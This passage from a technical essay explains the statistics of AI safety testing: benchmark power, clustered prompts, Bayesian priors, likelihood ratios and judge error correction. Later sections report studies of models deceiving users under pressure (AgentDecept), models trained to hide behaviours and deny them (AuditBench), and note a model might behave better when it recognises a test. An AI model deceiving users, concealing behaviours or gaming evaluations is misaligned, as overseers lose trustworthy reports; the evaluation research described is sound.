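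Kaur simulated this comparison for eight public test suites, running each setting 8,000 times. None reached 80% power. The table shows the suites with the lowest and highest results and two others that researchers often use. Its last column gives the chance that a model with a 1% failure rate would pass with no failures.

| Test suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Chance that a 1% model has no failures |
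|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 8.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.5% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 0.0% |

AdvBench is therefore large enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, but a comparison using it would usually miss a drop from 1% to 0.5%. Even if the new model never failed, Fisher's exact test on 520 prompts per model would detect the improvement over a model that fails 1% of the time in only 59% of comparisons. The suites are better at detecting changes in common failures, and half of them were large enough to detect a drop from 8% to 4%. These figures depend only on the number of prompts, not their quality. XSTest's 250 prompts, for example, are harmless requests that measure whether a model refuses too often.

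Testers can gain some power by giving both models the same prompts. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) did this to measure the effect of a harness, a layer of rules and safety instructions around a model. On 150 test items, the harness corrected four of GPT-5.3-Codex's responses and made ten worse. McNemar's test uses only these 14 items. If the harness made no difference, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur 18% of the time. The result does not show that the harness was harmful, let alone that it was safe.

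Low failure rates made the harness hard to assess. On 290 fresh items, the unsafe rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 2.8% to 0.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant. In a later round with six models and 300 items, Khan and colleagues found significant improvements in two models, from 12.9% to 7.1% and from 10.2% to 3.6%, with p-values of about 3.5%. Neither would remain significant after a Holm-Bonferroni correction for six models, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.83%.

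A non-significant result should be reported with the smallest difference that the test could reliably have found. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, calls this the minimum detectable effect. It advises against calculating power from the observed result, because that gives no information beyond the p-value.

### When trials are not independent

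The calculations so far assume that every trial provides new information. Test sets often break this assumption because they include rewordings of the same request, prompts that fill in a shared template or several sampled answers to one prompt. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) expanded 200 harmful requests into 216,486 test prompts in 60 languages, with up to 15 harmful variants of each request per language. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse many of the others, so the set is much less informative than 216,486 unrelated requests would be.

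Statisticians call a group of related trials a cluster and measure the similarity within clusters by the intraclass correlation, *ρ*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. If *ρ* is 0, the trials are as informative as independent ones. If it is 1, every trial in a cluster has the same outcome. With *m* trials per cluster, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

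design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 2,400 responses, 20 per prompt. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, so the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90 and the effective sample size was 407. Confidence intervals widen with the square root of the design effect, so they were about 2.4 times as wide as they would have been with 2,400 independent responses.

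The same problem could affect the company's 400 clean conversations. Suppose its testers wrote 40 templates and made ten variants of each. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between variants of the same template, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is 211. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of about 1.4% instead of 0.75%. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes variance and an effective sample size is not a real count of trials.

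A beta-binomial model is more accurate. It assumes that each template has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The parameters *a* and *b* set the average failure rate, *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the correlation, 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses this model for repeated attempts at the same request. The probability of *k* failures in *m* trials from one cluster is

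P(*k*) = C(*m*, *k*) · B(*k* + *a*, *m* − *k* + *b*) / B(*a*, *b*),

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *m*, and B is a standard mathematical function called the beta function. To find the upper bound after a clean test, the company looks for the average failure rate at which all 40 clusters would be clean 5% of the time. If the correlation is 0.1, the bound is 1.1%. It rises to 2.5% for a correlation of 0.5 and to 7.2% for a correlation of 1, when the 400 conversations amount to only 40 trials.

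A test with no failures can't show which of these bounds is right, because every cluster has the same result, leaving no variation to estimate *ρ* from. The company would have to take *ρ* from an earlier test with some failures, or assume a high value to be cautious. It could avoid most of the problem by writing 400 unrelated prompts and sampling one answer to each.

Each additional answer to the same prompt helps less than the one before. If the answers have correlation *ρ*, their effective number never exceeds 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.5 they carry no more information than two independent answers. The limit also applies to repeated ratings by a judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked language models to rate the same items ten times each, and on one test set the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent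 ones. Repeated sampling is still useful for estimating the failure probability of a particular prompt.

### Choosing and reporting the unit

Some studies still count every answer as a separate trial. *The Great Pretender* (2026) tested 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each and calculated its confidence intervals as if these were 5,000 independent trials. If the five results for each prompt were always the same, the intervals should have been more than twice as wide. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites the researcher Evan Miller, who warns against this practice and recommends averaging the answers to each question before calculating the uncertainty. It also cites a rule of thumb that the standard corrections need about 50 clusters, or groups of related answers, to be reliable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) is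 stricter than *The Great Pretender* and treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster. For one of its measurements, counting every row of data separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

The 2023 Claude 2 result described earlier shows how an unclear unit can limit what readers learn. Anthropic counted the prompts that drew a harmful response, 4 of 328, but not the harmful responses. Each prompt had five responses, so between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.22%. Anthropic noted that about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were problematic, which suggests a strong correlation within prompts. The rate for prompts also depends on the number of samples, since a sixth response to each prompt might have revealed a fifth prompt that could draw a harmful response.

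Newer tests can have a similar structure. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes a test of Claude Sonnet 5.5's political even-handedness that used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, or nine per topic. If results within a topic had a correlation of 0.1, the test would be about as precise as one with 750 independent pairs.

A single trial may be much larger than a prompt. If an expert tries to provoke a failure with 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous answers, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because the attempts depend on one another. A second trial requires a fresh start, with a different person or random seed. Zhu and Chang simulated 3,456,000 episodes but based their safety bound on the 20 separate components they had tested.

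Testers often start agents from prepared points partway through a task. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the meaning of a clean result then depends on how much progress an agent loses when an attempt fails. Suppose a harmful task has two steps, each with a 1% chance of success. An agent that must start again after every failure has about a 1% chance of completing the task in 100 attempts. If it keeps its progress and uses each attempt on the next unfinished step, the chance is 26%.

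Readers can judge a result only if they know which decisions the testers made before seeing it. Kaur recommends that testers register their plan in advance. For a small check, the plan should state:

- the definition of a failure, the judge and the unit that counts as one trial
- the source of the test inputs and the number of answers per prompt
- the tolerated failure rate and the confidence level
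- the number of trials and the acceptance number, or the full stopping rule for a sequential test
- the harm categories, any correction for testing several, and the smallest difference worth detecting if the test compares models
- the treatment of trials that produce no usable answer

In a small check, one missing item can change the verdict. Khan and colleagues used a rule that rejected any update to their harness that raised the unsafe rate. The rule wrongly rejected one update because a technical error had removed a test item, so the rate was one failure in 89 instead of one in 90. They then changed the rule to compare only items that both versions had completed, and recorded both decisions.

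Afterwards, testers should report the exact numbers of trials and failures for the same unit. Kaur also asks for the correlation within clusters, or a cautious upper limit on it, along with both the exact confidence bound and one that allows for clustering. The report should list any departures from the plan and any cases that the testers could not assess. Zhu and Chang, for example, reported 17 of their 72 combinations of component and operating condition as not evaluated, rather than safe, because the simulation had produced too little data to score them.

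## How much should a good result change one's belief?

The same test result can justify very different beliefs, depending on what people knew beforehand. Suppose the company's engineers know that their chat assistant fails either once in 100 conversations or once in 10,000, but not which. An assistant with the higher rate would get through 400 conversations without a failure 1.8% of the time, and one with the lower rate 96.1% of the time. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.0187, which Bayes' theorem uses to update the odds:

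odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

If the engineers gave the higher rate a 50% probability before the test, they should give it 1.8% afterwards. If they started at 90%, they should give it 14%, because the odds fall from 9:1 to about 0.17:1. The 95% upper confidence bound is 0.75% in both cases, because its calculation doesn't use the starting belief.

Statisticians call the belief before the test the prior and the belief after it the posterior. Since a failure rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a full prior is a curve that spreads probability over that whole range. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the posterior curve is proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of such a result at failure rate *p*. Scaling it so that the total probability is 1 gives

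(*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The posterior probability that the failure rate is at most *b* is then 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁺¹. After 400 clean conversations, the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.744%, very close to the confidence bound of 0.746%.

The two figures agree only because of the uniform prior, which is less neutral than it looks. It assigns the same probability to a failure rate between 50% and 51% as to one below 1%, which few people would believe of a model trained to be safe. It also gives rates below one in 100,000 a probability of only one in 100,000 before the test and 0.4% after 400 clean conversations. Someone with good reason to expect a very low rate would draw a different conclusion from the same data.

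### An even chance of repeating the record

The posterior also gives the chance that the assistant will keep working without a failure. For a known rate *p*, the chance of *m* further clean trials is (1 − *p*)ᵐ. Averaging this over the posterior curve gives

∫ (1 − *p*)ᵐ (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. If the second run is as long as the first, *m* equals *n* and the chance is

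(*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1).

After 400 conversations without a failure, the chance that the next 400 will also be clean is 401/801, or 50.06%. The chance of an equally long clean run is close to one half for any test of more than a few trials, so even a clean record of ten million conversations would give only about an even chance of another ten million. A clean record supports confident predictions only over runs much shorter than itself. The company's assistant has a 91% chance of completing 40 more conversations without a failure, but only a 0.04% chance of completing a day with a million.

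Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same result for software that runs continuously. They used a prior meant to represent complete ignorance. With this prior, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of surviving another *t* hours, which is one half when the two periods are equal. They were concerned with software for uses such as flight control, where a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An assessor who started with this prior would have to see a billion hours without failure to put the chance of another billion at one half.

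Most of the confidence in such a low rate must therefore come from the prior. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an assessor can test a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. The assessor must already believe it has roughly that chance before the test starts.

### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

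Butler and Finelli made a similar argument at NASA, without priors, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a flight computer has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

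Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't avoid the problem. Common faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which only more testing would reveal.

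Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But testers cannot confirm independence at that level. Butler and Finelli point out that if joint failures happened once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would probably reveal none. They also cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the failures were independent.

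These arguments apply less strictly to language models, because the obstacle in Butler and Finelli's examples is time. They calculate that testing a system that receives one input a month would take only 16 days if testers could run ten inputs a second. A developer can run many copies of a language model in parallel, so it is feasible to run the roughly 300,000 trials without a failure needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000. But someone has to decide whether each output was a failure, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an output often takes longer than producing it.

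Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reached a similar view when they revisited their argument. Faster computers had made very long tests practical, so the main doubts were now about the test equipment and the program that checks the outputs. They also argued that the lowest failure probability a test can support depends on the system and on the evidence people can gather about it. They rejected the common reading of their earlier work as setting that limit at one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for all systems.

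### Starting from a partial belief

If the prior matters this much, an assessor needs to be able to defend it, and hardly anyone can defend a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000". Infinitely many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

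Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed the idea in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, after a dispute over Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of one in 10,000 for the reactor's software-based protection system, and the regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. Part of the reasoning was that high confidence in the stronger figure made it safe to treat the weaker one as true. Bishop and colleagues examined when such reasoning is valid.

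An expert's confidence that a system rarely fails gives only a weak bound on its chance of failure before testing, but the bound improves quickly as the system passes trials. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 2,000, or 0.05%. In the worst case, the remaining 1% of belief falls on a system that always fails, so the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1.05%. A system that always fails cannot pass even one trial, so testing soon rules out the worst possibilities. After 50 clean trials, the worst-case chance of failure is 0.057%. It never falls below 0.05%, because the expert has not said how likely the lower failure rates are.

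Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, adapted the method to give the probability that a failure rate is below a chosen limit. For example, the company's assessors might be 90% sure before the test that the assistant fails in at most one conversation in 10,000. They want to know how sure they can be, after 400 conversations without a failure, that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000.

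1. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly one in 10,000, the highest rate that the assessors' statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above one in 1,000, because an unacceptable assistant with that rate has the best chance of passing.
2. An assistant with the lower rate passes the test with probability 0.9999⁴⁰⁰, or 96.1%. One with the higher rate passes with probability 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 67.0%.
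3. Bayes' theorem gives a posterior probability of (0.9 × 0.961)/(0.9 × 0.961 + 0.1 × 0.670), or 92.8%.

Any other prior that fits the assessors' statement would give at least 92.8%. To reach 95%, the company would need 830 clean conversations. That is over 2,000 fewer than the 2,995 needed for an ordinary 95% confidence bound of one in 1,000, although the two kinds of 95% mean different things. If the assessors had been only 10% sure beforehand, the company would need 5,710. The two methods require the same number of conversations when prior confidence is about 56%.

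Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. The ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to support the claim that the cars have no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. The conservative method uses the prior belief that the cars are 100 times safer, and it requires 69 million miles if the assessor is 90% sure of that belief and 476 million if 10% sure.

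A single failure can eliminate the reduction in test miles. Zhao and colleagues considered a test with one fatality and a stricter limit of about four fatal accidents per billion miles. An assessor with a uniform prior would need 1.15 billion miles in total, but the conservative method would require 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. The assessor's statement allows the good cars to be almost perfect, and such cars would hardly ever have a fatal accident. Under the worst-case prior, the fatality is therefore strong evidence that the cars are bad.

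### Doubts about independence

The calculations so far assume independent trials. The design effect corrects for correlation when testers know roughly how strong it is, but often they only suspect that it exists. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include that suspicion in the prior.

One model has two unknowns, the failure rate *x* and the probability *λ* that one failure is followed by another. If *λ* equals *x*, the trials are independent. If *λ* is larger, failures cluster and so do successes. In the extreme case, *λ* is 1 and every trial has the same outcome as the first. The probability of passing every trial is then 1 − *x*, or 99.9% for a failure rate of one in 1,000, whether the test has ten trials or ten million.

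The assessor states a prior for the failure rate and the probability that the trials are positively or negatively correlated. The method again takes the least favourable case. In Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor gives each kind of correlation a 5% probability. As clean trials accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is low rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. If the assessor were certain that the trials were independent, this confidence would keep rising towards 100%. The possibility of negative correlation makes no visible difference.

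A simplified version of the company's case shows how this happens. Suppose the assessors split their 10% doubt equally between two possibilities. In both, the assistant fails just over once in 1,000 conversations, but the trials are independent in one and fully correlated in the other. After 400 clean conversations, the assessors' confidence is 91.2%, instead of the 92.8% it would be if all their doubt were on the independent case. It peaks at 92.9% after about 2,200 clean conversations and falls to 86.9% after 10,000, so no clean test, however long, would bring it to 95%.

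A very long clean record can lower confidence in an assistant because it makes a faulty test more plausible. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 conversations has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 without a failure, while a test that cannot reveal failures will almost always come out clean. Salako and Zhao mention two possible faults: the tests may be unusually easy, or the program that checks the outputs may be missing failures. More trials of the same kind would not show whether the test is faulty, but running the checking program on known failures could.

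The result also assumes that even a good system fails sometimes. If the assessor thinks the system might have no faults at all, a long clean record is no longer surprising, and Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which confidence falls much less. Allowing for a faultless system may suit a short program that engineers have proved correct. It is harder to defend for a language model, which draws its words at random and usually gives even very unlikely ones some chance.

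### Where the starting belief comes from

One objection is that the partial belief needs evidence of its own. In the company's original example, with independent trials, the assessors would have to be 93% sure of the stronger claim beforehand to be 95% sure of the weaker one after 400 clean conversations, so almost all of their final confidence would come from their own prior estimate.

Good evidence for such a number is hard to find. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could have a simple safety system, separate from its machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. But they still describe justifying strong enough priors for very low accident rates as an unsolved problem. Bishop and colleagues say that experts are poor at judging very small probabilities. Littlewood and Wright (1995) report in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* that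 a good record from earlier products helps only modestly.

Defenders of the method reply that any Bayesian calculation needs a prior, and that a partial one contains fewer unsupported assumptions. Those assumptions can make a large difference, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) show in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean trials give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be clean. When Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst within each range, the same conclusion took 46,861 clean trials. The difference came entirely from how the uniform prior spreads probability within each range, which an assessor may have no evidence for.

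Salako and Muhammad also answer the complaint that such results are too conservative. They argue that a worst-case result shows which unfavourable conclusions the evidence has not yet ruled out, and that an assessor who finds it too harsh can look for evidence to support a more detailed prior. This is a good defence of the method, but the assessor still has to find that evidence. A company with no independent grounds for its 90% should start from a lower figure, and below 56% the method requires more testing than the ordinary bound.

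### How far one result can move the odds

Another approach is to report only the likelihood ratio and let readers apply it to their own prior odds. Kaur uses it to compare two possible failure rates, a higher one that would be unacceptable and a lower one that would be acceptable. In most of the examples, the lower rate is half the higher one. After *n* clean trials, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − higher rate)/(1 − lower rate)]ⁿ.

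For failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean test with the 520 prompts of AdvBench gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 43.5%. Choosing a different lower rate would not help much. Even a lower rate of zero would give a ratio of 0.59, because a model with a 0.1% failure rate passes the test 59% of the time.

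Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which a single result can move the odds within a fixed testing budget. A clean result is the strongest evidence a 520-prompt test can give for the lower rate, so the ceiling in that direction is 0.77. Rescoring or regrouping the same outputs cannot move the odds further, but using a judge that detects more failures can, because the test then collects different information. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can halve the odds only if the higher rate is above about one in 72,000.

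One failure in the 520 prompts can also change the odds. The table gives the likelihood ratio for both results. A ratio below 1 favours the lower rate, and a ratio above 1 favours the higher one.

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Likelihood ratio after no failures | Likelihood ratio after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
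| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 1.00 | 1.99 |

As failures become rarer, a clean test tells an evaluator almost nothing, while one failure comes close to doubling the odds of the higher rate. The two results are equally strong when the higher rate is approximately

ln(1/*r*)/(2*n*(1 − *r*)),

where *r* is the lower rate divided by the higher one. For 520 prompts and an *r* of one half, this is 0.133%, or about one in 750. Below that rate, one observed failure is stronger evidence than none. The crossing point falls in proportion to the number of prompts, so a test ten times as large would have one ten times lower.

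Above the crossing point the clean result is stronger evidence, which Kaur presents as a defence of ordinary safety tests. But above 0.267% both results favour the lower rate. A model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is also a good sign. These figures apply only to the question of which rate is correct. One confirmed example almost settles whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all, while a clean test provides very little evidence on that question.

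### How much evidence is enough

Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/*L*. Since those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the test has to produce a likelihood ratio no higher than

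1/(*L* × prior odds).

Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The likelihood ratio then has to be 0.01 or lower to justify release. If the lower rate is half the higher one, reaching that limit takes 915 clean trials when the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. If the regulator started with only a 10% probability that the model was unsafe, the limit would rise to 0.09, and a higher rate of 0.1% would require 4,813 clean trials. The rule makes the prior explicit but still depends on it, so two regulators who judge the two errors the same way and see the same test results can reach different decisions.

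Improving a test can be a more efficient way to get strong evidence than lengthening it. Kaur gives the example of an expert campaign that makes 90% of unsafe models fail but only 10% of acceptable ones. If a model passes one such campaign, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. An ordinary test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match this if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. If the campaign made 85% of acceptable models fail instead of 10%, the ratio would be only 0.67, so a high success rate against unsafe models is not enough to make a campaign informative.

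The percentages in this example are illustrative, and evaluators would have to measure the real ones. They can measure the first by running the campaign on a reference model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests succeed against them. Even a published figure could be too high for a new model that recognises the test and behaves better during it. The second percentage is harder to measure because it requires models already known to be acceptable.

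## How is a detection rate established from few examples?

How precisely engineers can estimate a detector's detection rate depends on how many true failures it has been tested on, not on how many outputs it has screened. A million harmless outputs would reveal its false-alarm rate very precisely but leave its detection rate unknown, because they contain no failures to detect. The company's engineers tested their detector on 40 planted failures, so their sample size for the detection rate is 40, however many conversations the detector has screened since.

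The detector caught 38 of the 40. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is the detection rate at which a result this good would have a probability of only 5%:

P(38 or more caught out of 40) = 0.05.

The binomial distribution gives a lower bound of 85.1% on the detection rate. The detector missed 5% of the planted failures, but its true miss rate could be almost 15%. The table shows how slowly the bound improves with more planted failures.

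| True failures in the test | Lower bound if the detector catches 95% | Lower bound if it catches all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 78.4% | 86.1% |
| 40 | 85.1% | 92.8% |
| 100 | 89.8% | 97.0% |
| 200 | 91.7% | 98.5% |

To claim a detection rate of at least 99%, the engineers would need to test 299 failures and detect all of them. Ruling out a 1% failure rate also takes 299 trials without a failure, because the calculation is the same with misses in place of failures. As with prompts, 40 variants of a few examples would provide less information than 40 unrelated examples.

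A single overall rate can also hide a weakness. Suppose the planted failures were 30 insults and ten leaks of personal data, and the detector caught all the insults but only eight of the leaks. The lower bound for leaks alone is 49%. If most real failures are leaks, the overall bound of 85% is misleading.

### Where the test failures come from

Engineers can collect failures from real use, write examples, or train a model to misbehave. Real failures are the most relevant but the hardest to get. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, collecting 40 failures would take about 400,000 conversations, and reviewers would have to find them without the detector's help, because the conversations it flags don't include the failures it misses. Failures reported by users may not be representative, because people are more likely to report obvious failures than subtle ones.

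Even tests designed to provoke failures may yield too few examples of some kinds of failure. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 variants of everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase. Each variant put the model under pressure, for instance through a broken tool. An automated judge compared what each model told the user with what it had done. Outright false claims were the most common form of deception for most models. There were so few cases of concealment and evasive wording that Zhang and colleagues had another model write more to train their detectors.

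Written examples take little effort to produce and can cover failures that have never happened, but they are based on the assumption that the writer knows what a real failure would look like. They pose a further problem for detectors that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, because a model reading a written lie may not be in the same internal state as one that is lying. Zhang and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they fed all the transcripts through a single open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read its activations instead of those of the models that had produced the deception.

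A model trained to misbehave, which researchers call a model organism, can produce as many failures as they need. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares such models to laboratory mice with induced diseases. The models are useful if deliberate training produces failures like those that arise by accident. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes three checks: the model shows the intended behaviour reliably, keeps its general abilities, and has no unnatural features in its writing or activations that would identify it as a model organism. Some of the earlier projects it reviews reported only the first check.

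The way researchers plant a behaviour can change the measured detection rate more than twofold. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group is closer to a future model whose problem was not planted, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on many kinds of model. They also warn that narrow training may leave traces that make all 56 models unrealistically easy to investigate.

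Models that behave similarly may not be equally easy to detect either. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports detectors that caught one hostile model 96% to 100% of the time and largely missed another that behaved almost identically. The company should therefore report its detection rate separately for each source of failures, and apply the 85% bound only to failures like the 40 it planted.

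### Correcting for a judge's errors

If a judge's detection rate and false-alarm rate are known, they can be used to correct the failure rate it reports. The judge flags some true failures and some harmless outputs, so

flag rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true failure rate gives

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate)/(detection rate − false-alarm rate).

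Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. If a judge with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate flags 5% of replies, the corrected failure rate is (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 3.4%.

Now suppose that the company's detector had labelled the 400 test conversations without any human reviewers, that it flagged none of them, and that it never raises false alarms. The correction then reduces to the flag rate divided by the detection rate. Both are uncertain, so the company can calculate a 97.5% bound for each:

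1. No flags in 400 conversations gives an upper bound of 0.918% on the flag rate.
2. Catching 38 of 40 planted failures gives a lower bound of 83.1% on the detection rate.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives an upper bound of 1.1% on the failure rate.

Each of the first two bounds has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the result holds with at least 95% confidence. With perfect reviewers, the bound was 0.75%. The assumption about false alarms does not affect this result, because false alarms could only have added flags and there were none. The assumption that real failures resemble the planted ones matters much more. If the detector caught only half of real failures, the clean result would be compatible with a failure rate of about 1.5%, even if the company knew the detection rate exactly.

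When a judge raises false alarms, uncertainty about the false-alarm rate can make the judge useless for showing that failures are rare. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this situation. People label a small set of outputs to estimate the judge's detection and false-alarm rates, and the judge then labels a large set. The model passes if the judge's flag rate is far enough below what would be expected if the model failed at the highest tolerable rate.

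Suppose the company tolerates a failure rate of 1% and uses the judge with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. The judge would flag 2.88% of replies from a model that fails 1% of the time and 2% from a model that never fails. If the estimates of the judge's two rates rest on 50 failures and 500 harmless replies, and the judge labels 10,000 more replies, then under Feng and colleagues' formula a model passes only if the judge flags less than about 1.8% of them. Even a model that never fails would pass only about 40% of the time. Labelling more failures would hardly help, because over 90% of the variance comes from estimating the false-alarm rate on 500 harmless replies. Without the judge, people could rule out a 1% failure rate by labelling 299 randomly drawn replies and finding no failures.

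Feng and colleagues found that a judge-based test is better than direct human labelling only if the judge is good enough. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set first, then putting the remaining effort into failures or harmless cases, whichever contribute more to the uncertainty.

### How wrong a judge can be

An automated judge can report a failure rate several times the rate found by human raters. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions on subjects such as health and finance using retrieved documents, some of them misleading. Three small models from the Qwen family judged how dangerous the answers were, and two people rated a sample of 194. The people rated 15% of the sample, about 29 answers, as dangerous. The table compares the judges' ratings with the human ones. Its last column is approximate because it is calculated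 from the rounded figures in the other two.

| Judge | Share rated dangerous | False-alarm rate | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 41% | 38% | 58% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 55% | 50% | 83% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 32% | 24% | 77% |

The smallest judge's danger rate was nearly three times the rate from human ratings. Yu and colleagues found that the judges often misclassified safe discussions of a risk as dangerous advice. Comparisons between conditions were also unreliable. In the smallest judge's ratings, Mistral-7B's danger rate rose from 18% to 57% when it was asked to reconcile conflicting documents first. In a later human-rated sample, the rate was 6% without the instruction and 5% with it.

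The correction could remove the average bias, but it would magnify other errors because it divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. For the smallest judge, this difference is about 0.2, so a three-point error in the flag rate would become a 15-point error in the corrected failure rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting this difference, known as Youden's *J*, before relying on any corrected result.

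A judge's error rates may also change with the model it is judging. Fiedler had two judges mark answers to biology questions from two models. One judge had a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the other had 0.18 and 0.53. Using error rates measured on one model to correct the results of both can make the better model look worse, and in one case it did so with high confidence. People therefore need to check the judge on each model's answers, at least until they have evidence that its error rates are stable.

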